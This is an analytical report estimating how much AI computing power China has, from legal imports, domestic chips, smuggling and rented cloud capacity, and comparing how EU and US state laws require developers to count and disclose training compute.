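ChinaTalk is most confident about the chips that China bought legally, because the sellers are public companies. Each time the US tightened its rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that still complied, so China's legal fleet is a record of successive regulations:

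| Chip | Last legal sales | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Varies | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls, so nobody knows exactly how many went to China.

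ChinaTalk left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip that the US had since agreed to let China buy. Those orders could change the total considerably. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000.

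An H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100. The Hong Kong stockpile would therefore add a third to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. Until Beijing approves the shipments, an analyst working from sales records could count 600,000 H100e that no Chinese developer can use.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chipmakers had supplied 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 78% of that, from about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba's chip unit sold about 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500 H100e. Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon each contributed between 25,000 and 45,000 H100e.

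The unit counts come largely from company reports. ChinaTalk is less sure that the chips perform as advertised, because independent testers have not been able to measure Huawei's systems. Epoch AI found, based on rated speed, that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but it gives the same caution.

China still produces little AI compute by world standards. In a forecast updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

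### Smuggled chips

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Estimating the total is harder, because analysts see only the cases that investigators or reporters have uncovered.

ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. For 2024, it used an estimate of 140,000 chips by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk raised that median by 30%, from 240,000, because of a court case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips toward China.

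ChinaTalk's conversion for 2024 is probably too high because it counted every chip as one H100e, although about a third of the chips in the think tank's model were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the same 2024 estimate to 103,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many smuggled chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many reach users in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

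For the first flow, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of the H100e:

- Supermicro employees allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI takes other passages to mean that at least half of all the diverted chips did.
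- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then lowers the total by assuming that the allegations are about 80% accurate and allowing for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It raises the total to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that outsiders have detected about 25% of all diversion. That rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

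The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, so the same cases could imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. A footnote in the analysis gives the upper end as 60%, so even the range is slightly unclear.

For the second flow, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters can find dealers because reselling these chips isn't illegal in China. One investigation found more than 70 distributors, and another found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that users import without a dealer. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

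Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is narrower than the interval from either method alone, partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single draw. The narrowing would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both estimates probably use some of the same news reports and include some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is likely wider.

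Smuggled chips would make up 19% of the AI compute in China at the bottom of the interval, 35% at the median and 57% at the top. These shares assume that legal imports and domestic production total about 1.2 million H100e, as Epoch AI estimates.

Epoch AI's median is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 compared with 378,000). Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e. Chip counts and H100e are easy to confuse when people repeat these estimates. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. If that is Epoch AI's chip count, a reader who mistook it for H100e would understate Epoch AI's estimate by about 30%.

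### What trade records add

Customs data provide some evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price of roughly $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those chips may also be in Epoch AI's list of cases, so adding the two numbers could count them twice.

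Smuggling seems to have grown sharply in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) identifies at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in that year's public trade statistics. At the same price, that is about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median for the previous two years combined.

Mismatched trade records are normal, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. The category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless many of them contained AI chips.

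Nanos and colleagues, who also use private data, conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming this figure refers to IT power, the chips provide about 1.0 million H100e if they are all H100s and 1.8 million if they are all GB200s. Both estimates are well above Epoch AI's median, but another year of smuggling could explain much of the difference.

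### Chips rented abroad

The largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total is the compute that Chinese firms could use outside China, which it estimates at 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. US export controls generally allow Chinese firms to use compute abroad, subject to restrictions on particular customers and uses.

ChinaTalk started with clusters it could link to Chinese companies. ByteDance's cluster in Johor is the biggest, and Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It added estimates, based on tender documents and news reports, for data centers in the US, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. It asked all four major US cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would help fill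 this gap.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could raise China's total by more than 60%. This is similar to ChinaTalk's count, in which rented chips add 56% to the chips inside China.

Chinese developers' distance from the rented chips matters little for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data center. A reader made this argument in response to a ChinaTalk article, which doubts that developers can use the chips for such runs because signals take too long to travel from China. The reader thought China's limits on sending user data abroad were a more serious obstacle.

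A developer can also lose rented chips much faster than chips it owns. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. ChinaTalk's figure for spring 2026 may therefore poorly reflect what Chinese firms could rent by December.

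### How wide is the range on the total?

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total. Those limits are almost exactly the sum of the four components' low ends and the sum of their high ends. Adding them this way assumes that the four estimates are all too high or all too low together. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Some errors may offset each other. A chip that a Malaysian company bought might still be in Malaysia, serving a Chinese customer over the internet, or it might be in a warehouse in Shenzhen. If an analyst puts it in the wrong category, one component of the estimate is too high and the other too low, but the total is right. If the analyst counts it in both, the total is too high.

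### Counting workloads instead of chips

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by a different author who worked backward from what people in China do with AI. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had estimated about 2.8 million H100e.

The second method has five steps:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Inference running at any moment | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference, if 55% are busy | 431,000 |
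| Chips for training | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed fleet | 558,000 |
| Total fleet, if 20% is in use | 2.8 million |

Business use of AI through APIs is the largest inference category, at 50,000 H100e. The author started from OpenAI's report on its business customers, guessed the size of the rest of the US market and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% as large. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for Douyin, use another 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for a further 45,000, the estimate the author is least confident about.

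The author converts tokens to chips inconsistently between categories. For business customers, he uses 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, which is much lower than DeepSeek's reported rate. But he estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, or 16 times the business rate. Using the higher rate would reduce the estimate for business use from 50,000 H100e to about 3,000.

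For training, the author took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and added 50%, on the theory that Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimated how many runs 20 companies and state bodies carry out each year, and added video, image and self-driving models. The total was 298 million H100e-hours, equivalent to about 71 of the enlarged V3 runs. He assumed that training chips work for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, or 2,336 hours:

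298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Only about 50 million of those hours are for research separate from producing models, although the author also allowed for some experiments within each company's runs. Z.ai and MiniMax used most of their R&D compute for experiments, so the training estimate may be too low.

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The last step affects the result most. The author divides the minimum fleet by the share of China's chips that he thinks are in use at any moment. He considers 10% to 30% plausible and uses 20%, based on conversations and other people's estimates. The estimated total fleet is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

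Almost any utilization rate in that range would have seemed to confirm the supply count, because the count's own range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e corresponds to between 12% and 31% of the fleet being in use. The exact match at 2.8 million depends on assuming 20%, and the workload data give no reason to prefer 20% to 15% or 25%.

The calculation also counts idle time twice. Dividing by 55% already turns busy inference chips into installed ones, and the training figure already allows for eight idle months. The 20% is supposed to be the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, so the author should have applied it to busy chips alone. These are 237,000 H100e for inference and an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year), or 271,000 in all:

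| Share of all chips in use | Fleet as published | Fleet with idle time counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

This correction halves the central estimate. The estimate would return to 2.8 million only if fewer than 10% of the chips were in use, which is just outside the author's range.

The two counts also don't cover the same chips. The workload article describes its result as the chips that China has purchased, but more than a third of the supply count is chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The supply count includes 1.8 million chips inside China. The corrected workload count would match that figure if 15% of the chips were in use, but that share is also unknown, so this isn't strong confirmation either.

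A fleet that is 80% idle would be surprising given how short of compute Chinese companies seem to be. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* argues that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. There could be both a shortage and a mostly idle fleet if many chips are still in transit, are hard to program or belong to organizations that have little use for them. But a general shortage is a reason to expect that the fleet is busier, and therefore smaller, than the published workload estimate implies.

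The author's projections for the end of 2026 have the same problem. If inference demand grew fivefold and the share of chips in use stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e, or four times as many as before. China could hardly obtain that many in a year. Companies would more likely use their existing chips more heavily, ration access or use smaller models. Only a supply count can show whether China has the amount of compute that demand suggests it would like.

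### China's official figure

Counts of known data centers can't establish how much AI compute China has, because databases like the one Pilz and colleagues compiled cover only part of the world's total. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, they treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because there was too little information.

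China also publishes its own total for AI computing power. A reader of ChinaTalk's supply count pointed to a government speech that put it at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, or 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP per second (one petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second).

The conversion to H100s depends on whether that figure assumes 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Chinese official statistics on AI computing usually assume 16-bit, which would make the total about 1.6 million H100s. At 8-bit, it would be only 0.8 million, less than ChinaTalk's count of legal imports and Huawei chips alone, so the 16-bit reading is more plausible.

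The official figure appears to measure the rated capacity of equipment inside China. That makes it comparable to Epoch AI's customs-based share rather than to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which includes chips abroad. It does not measure how much of the equipment is in use or how well it performs. At 1.6 million H100e, it falls between ChinaTalk's totals for chips inside China excluding smuggled ones (1.37 million) and including them (1.82 million), so it doesn't show whether the owners of smuggled chips report them to the government.

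Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that China's industry ministry has also set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. If the target uses the same definition as the official figure for 2025, it is 6.2 times that figure and would require growth of about 44% a year. World capacity grew much faster than that in the past year, so China could meet the target and still end up with a smaller share of the world total.

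### Why H100e is a poor guide to inference

All these totals are in H100e, which ignores memory speed. Two fleets with the same total can therefore differ greatly in how many users they can serve or how many reinforcement-learning rollouts they can produce.

Even chips with the same rating can differ in inference performance. The H100 and H200 each count as one H100e. IFP, a US think tank, explains that they use the same processor, but the H200 is better at inference because it has more and faster memory.

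The problem is larger for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 for serving models. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that an H20 is exactly as good as an H100 at generating text but takes 6.7 times as long for work limited by arithmetic, such as reading prompts or updating weights. DeepSeek's customer traffic used about 42% of its chip time for reading and 58% for writing. In R1-Zero's RL run, generating and waiting took about 90% of the time. The value of the H20s then depends on the job:

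| Job | One H20 is worth | China's H20s are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Pure arithmetic, as in H100e | 0.15 H100 | 224,000 H100s |
| DeepSeek's customer traffic | 0.30 H100 | 440,000 H100s |
| An RL run like R1-Zero's | 0.64 H100 | 950,000 H100s |
| Generating text only | 1 H100 | 1.5 million H100s |

A developer could do even better by generating rollouts on H20s and updating the weights on other chips. China's H20s could therefore support several times as much RL as one would expect from their H100e. This matters because RL is the hardest kind of training for outsiders to observe.

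The newest Nvidia systems have also improved more at inference than in arithmetic, and most of them are outside China, so H100e doesn't necessarily understate China's whole share of inference capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as their arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index to find that agent capacity grew much faster than arithmetic capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

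If China's chips had matched the world average at the start of that year and not improved since, a 10% share of the world's H100e would now give China less than 6% of the world's agent capacity. China's smuggled and rented Blackwells would raise that share. Its H20s would too, at least for jobs that involve more writing than reading.

The mix of chips matters for training too. ChinaTalk says that Chinese developers need their best chips for it, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. It counts about 570,000 H100e of H800s and smuggled chips, more than four times the 128,000 H100e in its workload estimate for training. Either Chinese developers use much more compute for training than ChinaTalk estimates, or many of these chips are in places where no developer can combine them for a large run. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters of them harder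 to keep running.

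## What disclosure rules require developers to count

Developers have records of their own training runs, so governments could get much of the missing data by requiring developers to report it. The European Union and three US states already have laws that apply to models above a set amount of training compute, and all four count reinforcement learning (RL) toward that amount. But only the EU requires developers to report a model's training compute to a government, and none of the laws requires anyone to publish it.

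### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward the total. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

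The general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

The guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. They don't mention reinforcement learning, but rollouts are a kind of synthetic training data, so a developer probably has to count both the updates and the rollouts, including discarded ones.

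Developers can leave out the compute used for:

- exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments, if the only benefit is what people learned from them
- evaluations and safety testing
- training the reward models that score rollouts
- training another model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible

Serving customers doesn't count either, because it doesn't train the model.

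The rules on distillation affect comparisons between leaders and followers. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers should count the compute used to generate those answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the stronger model. The developer may have no way to know even the smaller amount. Read literally, the guidelines would require a company that trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing, to count the compute Anthropic used to generate them.

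Developers have to report their total compute to two significant figures, and it should be accurate to within 30%. If two developers both meet that margin, the true ratio between their models will differ from the reported ratio by a factor of at most 1.9. For the ratio between two of Epoch AI's most confident estimates, the 90% margin is a factor of 4.7. The figures reported to the EU could therefore confirm a twofold lead that public estimates can't.

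### When the EU gets the number

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, so the number it receives may be a forecast.

The forecast could also become outdated. The guidelines treat everything a developer later does to a pretrained model as part of the same model, and their notification rules don't require a new figure if the developer adds much more RL. If a developer built several generations on one base model, as OpenAI reportedly did, a single notification from before the heaviest RL might cover the whole series. However, developers have to keep their technical documentation up to date, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it.

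Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it to the public.

Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Four months earlier, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

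A higher threshold would spare smaller developers some work but make the Commission's records less useful for measuring leads. Even with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the records may omit important followers. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 are all between 3 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-235B would pass the threshold only if RL, synthetic data and other uncounted work more than doubled its estimated total.

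### The three state laws

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost identical wording.

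None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data, experiments or serving. Serving is clearly outside them, and experiments on other models probably are too. Synthetic data is less clear, because the laws list what the total "shall include," which leaves room to argue that other compute counts.

New York's frontier AI law originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, along with any model distilled from one of those. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers later removed the cost test and the distillation rule. A follower can now distill a covered model without coming under the law, as long as its own model stays below 10^26 operations.

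The state definitions also apply when a developer starts from someone else's model, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. Adding the estimated pretraining compute of Kimi K2.5 to that of Cursor's own training gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the states' threshold.

Few models are large enough for these laws to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

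### One model under both definitions

Suppose a developer trains a model with the amounts of compute below. The numbers are invented, and the synthetic data is private.

| Activity | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 | Counts | Counts |
| RL rollouts and updates | 3.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2.0 | Counts | Unclear |
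| Training a reward model | 0.3 | Doesn't count | Unclear |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | 20.0 | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Serving customers for a year | 50.0 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| **Total counted** | | **11.0** | **9.0 to 11.3** |

The developer would report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to the European Commission. In the three states, the model would be just below the threshold if synthetic data didn't count and just above it if it did, so whether the laws apply depends on how one reads the unclear wording. An outsider who multiplied parameters by pretraining tokens would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 45% less than the EU figure.

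Even the EU figure covers only 35% of this developer's R&D compute, because most of the rest went to experiments. Two developers could report the same total even if one ran ten times as many experiments.

Counting operations also makes RL look cheaper than it is. At $2 per H800-hour and 23% utilization, the pretraining would cost about $150 million. RL took half as many operations, but at 3.2% to 10% utilization it would cost between $170 million and $530 million.

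### Who sees the number

| Law | Who receives a compute figure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, for models above 10^25 FLOP | A summary of the training content |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | A safety framework and a report on each frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, though auditors may see the records | The same, plus a redacted audit report |

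California requires developers to report each model's release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security from the report, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

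A developer that publicly called its model a "frontier model" under one of these laws would reveal that training took more than 10^26 operations. That would be a useful lower limit for a model like GPT-5, which has no estimate in Epoch AI's table. Publishing the required report without using that label is weaker evidence, because developers can include the required information in the system cards they already publish, and they may publish system cards for smaller models too.

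New York and Illinois could ask large developers to report training compute without new legislation, by adding a line to the disclosure statement that these developers must file with each state. New York's law requires the statement to include the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, plus any other information requested by the state office responsible for the law. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives that state's emergency management agency a similar power.

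Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York have no such requirement. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, which might include compute records. Their reports must cover the company's compliance and internal controls, but don't have to cover its compute. The unredacted reports are exempt from public-records requests.

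California may eventually make its definition of a frontier model easier to check. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. One factor it must consider is whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. They usually can't now, because public estimates for closed models are too uncertain.

### What happened to the federal requirement

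The states took their threshold from a federal rule that is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's threshold mirrors the order's. The order also required companies to report the location and computing power of clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak.

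President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His administration later set up a voluntary system for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order creating it has no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

The cluster reports would have been especially useful for estimating leads because they covered capacity that companies might use for RL or experiments. Without them, analysts again rely on evidence from cooling equipment, building permits and whatever companies choose to disclose about their electrical power.

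### Identifying cloud customers

Cloud companies could supply some of the same information. They know how many chips each customer rents, which satellite images don't show. A "know your customer" rule would also require them to verify each customer's identity.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers and be able to shut down training of an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 doesn't include the requirement.

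The main proposal in Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat renting advanced chips over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then require licenses for these rentals, and cloud companies would have to check their buyers and users.

The House passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Tan reported in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (May 2026) that the House had passed a revised version, which had not yet become law.

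In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). BIS has less power over chips inside the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a US company for use in the country isn't an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. The new rule therefore doesn't make the bill unnecessary.

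Lawmakers introduced two narrower bills in 2026. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports could help investigators but wouldn't show total compute use. The China AI Power Report Act would require the government to assess China's chips, data centers and computing capacity each year for three years and compare them with those of the US. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the assessment would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex.

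### The arguments over visibility

Customer records would help most with the rented part of China's compute. Journalists have found individual deals. Tan cites a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion agreement that gives Tencent access to 15,000 through a Japanese cloud company. Together these deals come to about 43,000 H100e, or 4% of the compute ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms could use abroad.

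Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act care more about restricting China than measuring its compute. They argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip to a Chinese company while allowing the company to rent it. But a ban could leave the US knowing less about how Chinese developers use compute. US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so Tan argues that leaving access open might let them see what Chinese developers are doing. The agencies would lose this information if those developers moved to data centers outside US reach. A rule that required cloud companies to identify their customers without banning access would avoid much of this problem.

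The practical objections apply even if cloud companies only have to identify their customers. The companies would have to pay for the checks, and foreign data centers might avoid the requirement by buying Chinese chips. That risk is limited for now because China has few AI chips to export. A determined customer could also hide its identity with a shell company or divide its work among several providers. BIS would struggle to catch this because it is already stretched enforcing the hardware rules.

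Privacy is another obstacle. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they have the technical ability. Without monitoring, they could report that a customer rented 50,000 chips, but not whether it used them for RL or serving. Tan suggests auditing only customers on the US government's restricted list that rent more than a certain amount of compute. That would limit the cost and the intrusion, but smaller rentals would stay uncounted.

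Trade secrets are a stronger objection to public reports from developers. Even OpenAI's record of pretraining loss gave competitors some information, and a breakdown of compute could reveal how heavily a company was investing in RL. A single total would reveal much less. The EU's confidential reports reveal nothing to competitors, but they don't help outside analysts either.

### What stock-market filings add

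Companies that want to sell shares to the public have to give investors information they would otherwise keep private. In their prospectuses, Z.ai and MiniMax separated R&D compute from serving compute, but they didn't disclose how much compute went to RL.

Anthropic's 2026 filing gave its total compute expense and the approximate share spent on serving customers, so it covered the experiments and serving that training-compute laws leave out. But it didn't show how many chips Anthropic rented at each price.

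The best figures for OpenAI come from journalists' reports on its audited accounts and investor documents. OpenAI doesn't control which figures are published or when, so an analyst can't count on getting the same breakdown next year.

SpaceX is harder to assess because xAI is one part of a much larger business, as Google DeepMind is at Alphabet. But SpaceX's contracts are more informative, since its agreement with Google includes both a monthly payment and a number of GPUs, which few of Anthropic's or OpenAI's known contracts do.

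Filings and training reports would be most useful together. Pretraining and RL for the invented model above would cost roughly $320 million to $680 million, or 8% to 16% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on R&D compute in 2025. The European Commission could make that comparison for a real model, using the developer's confidential report and public accounts, but everyone else has only the accounts.

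## How much hidden compute could change an estimated lead

The EU's training-compute reports are confidential, so outsiders have to compare developers by the compute they can see. For a released model, the visible part is usually pretraining. If the hidden part is h times as large as the visible part, the developer's total is (1 + h) times what outsiders see. For a leader A and a follower B:

true ratio = visible ratio × (1 + h_A) ÷ (1 + h_B)

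The fraction at the end is the correction, and it equals 1 whenever h is the same for both rivals, even if h is very large. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute at both companies, an outsider who saw only those runs would miss 90% of the compute but still get the ratio right.

The correction converts into time just as a lead does:

change in the lead, in years = ln(correction) ÷ ln(annual growth)

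The growth rate is the follower's, and it should be for the same kind of compute as the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows 4- to 5-fold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

| Correction | At 2.5-fold growth | At 4-fold growth | At 5-fold growth |
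|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.3 months | 3.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 2 | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 2.7 | 13 months | 8.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |

The same correction changes the estimated lead by more time when compute grows slowly, and growth at the top developers may slow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they use about 80% of the total, and soon after that their compute can grow only as fast as the total does.

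Both values of h also have to be in the same unit. If reinforcement learning (RL) for Grok 4 took as much chip time as pretraining, h is 1 in chip time but only about 0.15 in operations, at the utilization rates estimated earlier. Measuring one company's h in chip time and the other's in operations could create a correction of 1.7 between two identical training runs.

### When one rival does much more RL

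Suppose RL adds 10% to one rival's pretraining compute and 200% to the other's, the ends of the range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. Counting RL then changes the estimated compute ratio between them by a factor of 3.0 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.7. That equals roughly eight months of compute growth at 4- to 5-fold per year.

Hidden RL compute can widen or reverse a visible lead, depending on which rival did more RL. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a visible lead of 2 to 1 is worth five and a half months. If the leader did the heavy RL, its true lead is 5.5 to 1, or more than 13 months. If the follower did the heavy RL, it is ahead by 1.4 to 1, or two and a half months.

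Two rivals would rarely be at opposite ends of the range. Suppose each rival's value of 1 + h is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.1 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale, independently of the other's. The correction would be no more than a factor of 2 in either direction about 90% of the time.

The uncertainty about RL compute is small compared with the uncertainty in most pretraining estimates. The 90% margin on the ratio between two of Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates is a factor of 4.7, and adding the uncertainty about RL raises it to only about 5.4. RL matters more when the developers of both models have published parameter and training-token counts, because it may then be the largest remaining unknown.

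Some pairs could differ by more than this range covers. Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 took about 5.7 times as much compute as the model it started from, while Kourabi and Patel estimated about 5% for post-training at Alibaba. Together these give a correction factor of 6.4, or 15 months at 4.5-fold growth a year. But Cursor's figure includes more than RL, and few developers start from another company's model.

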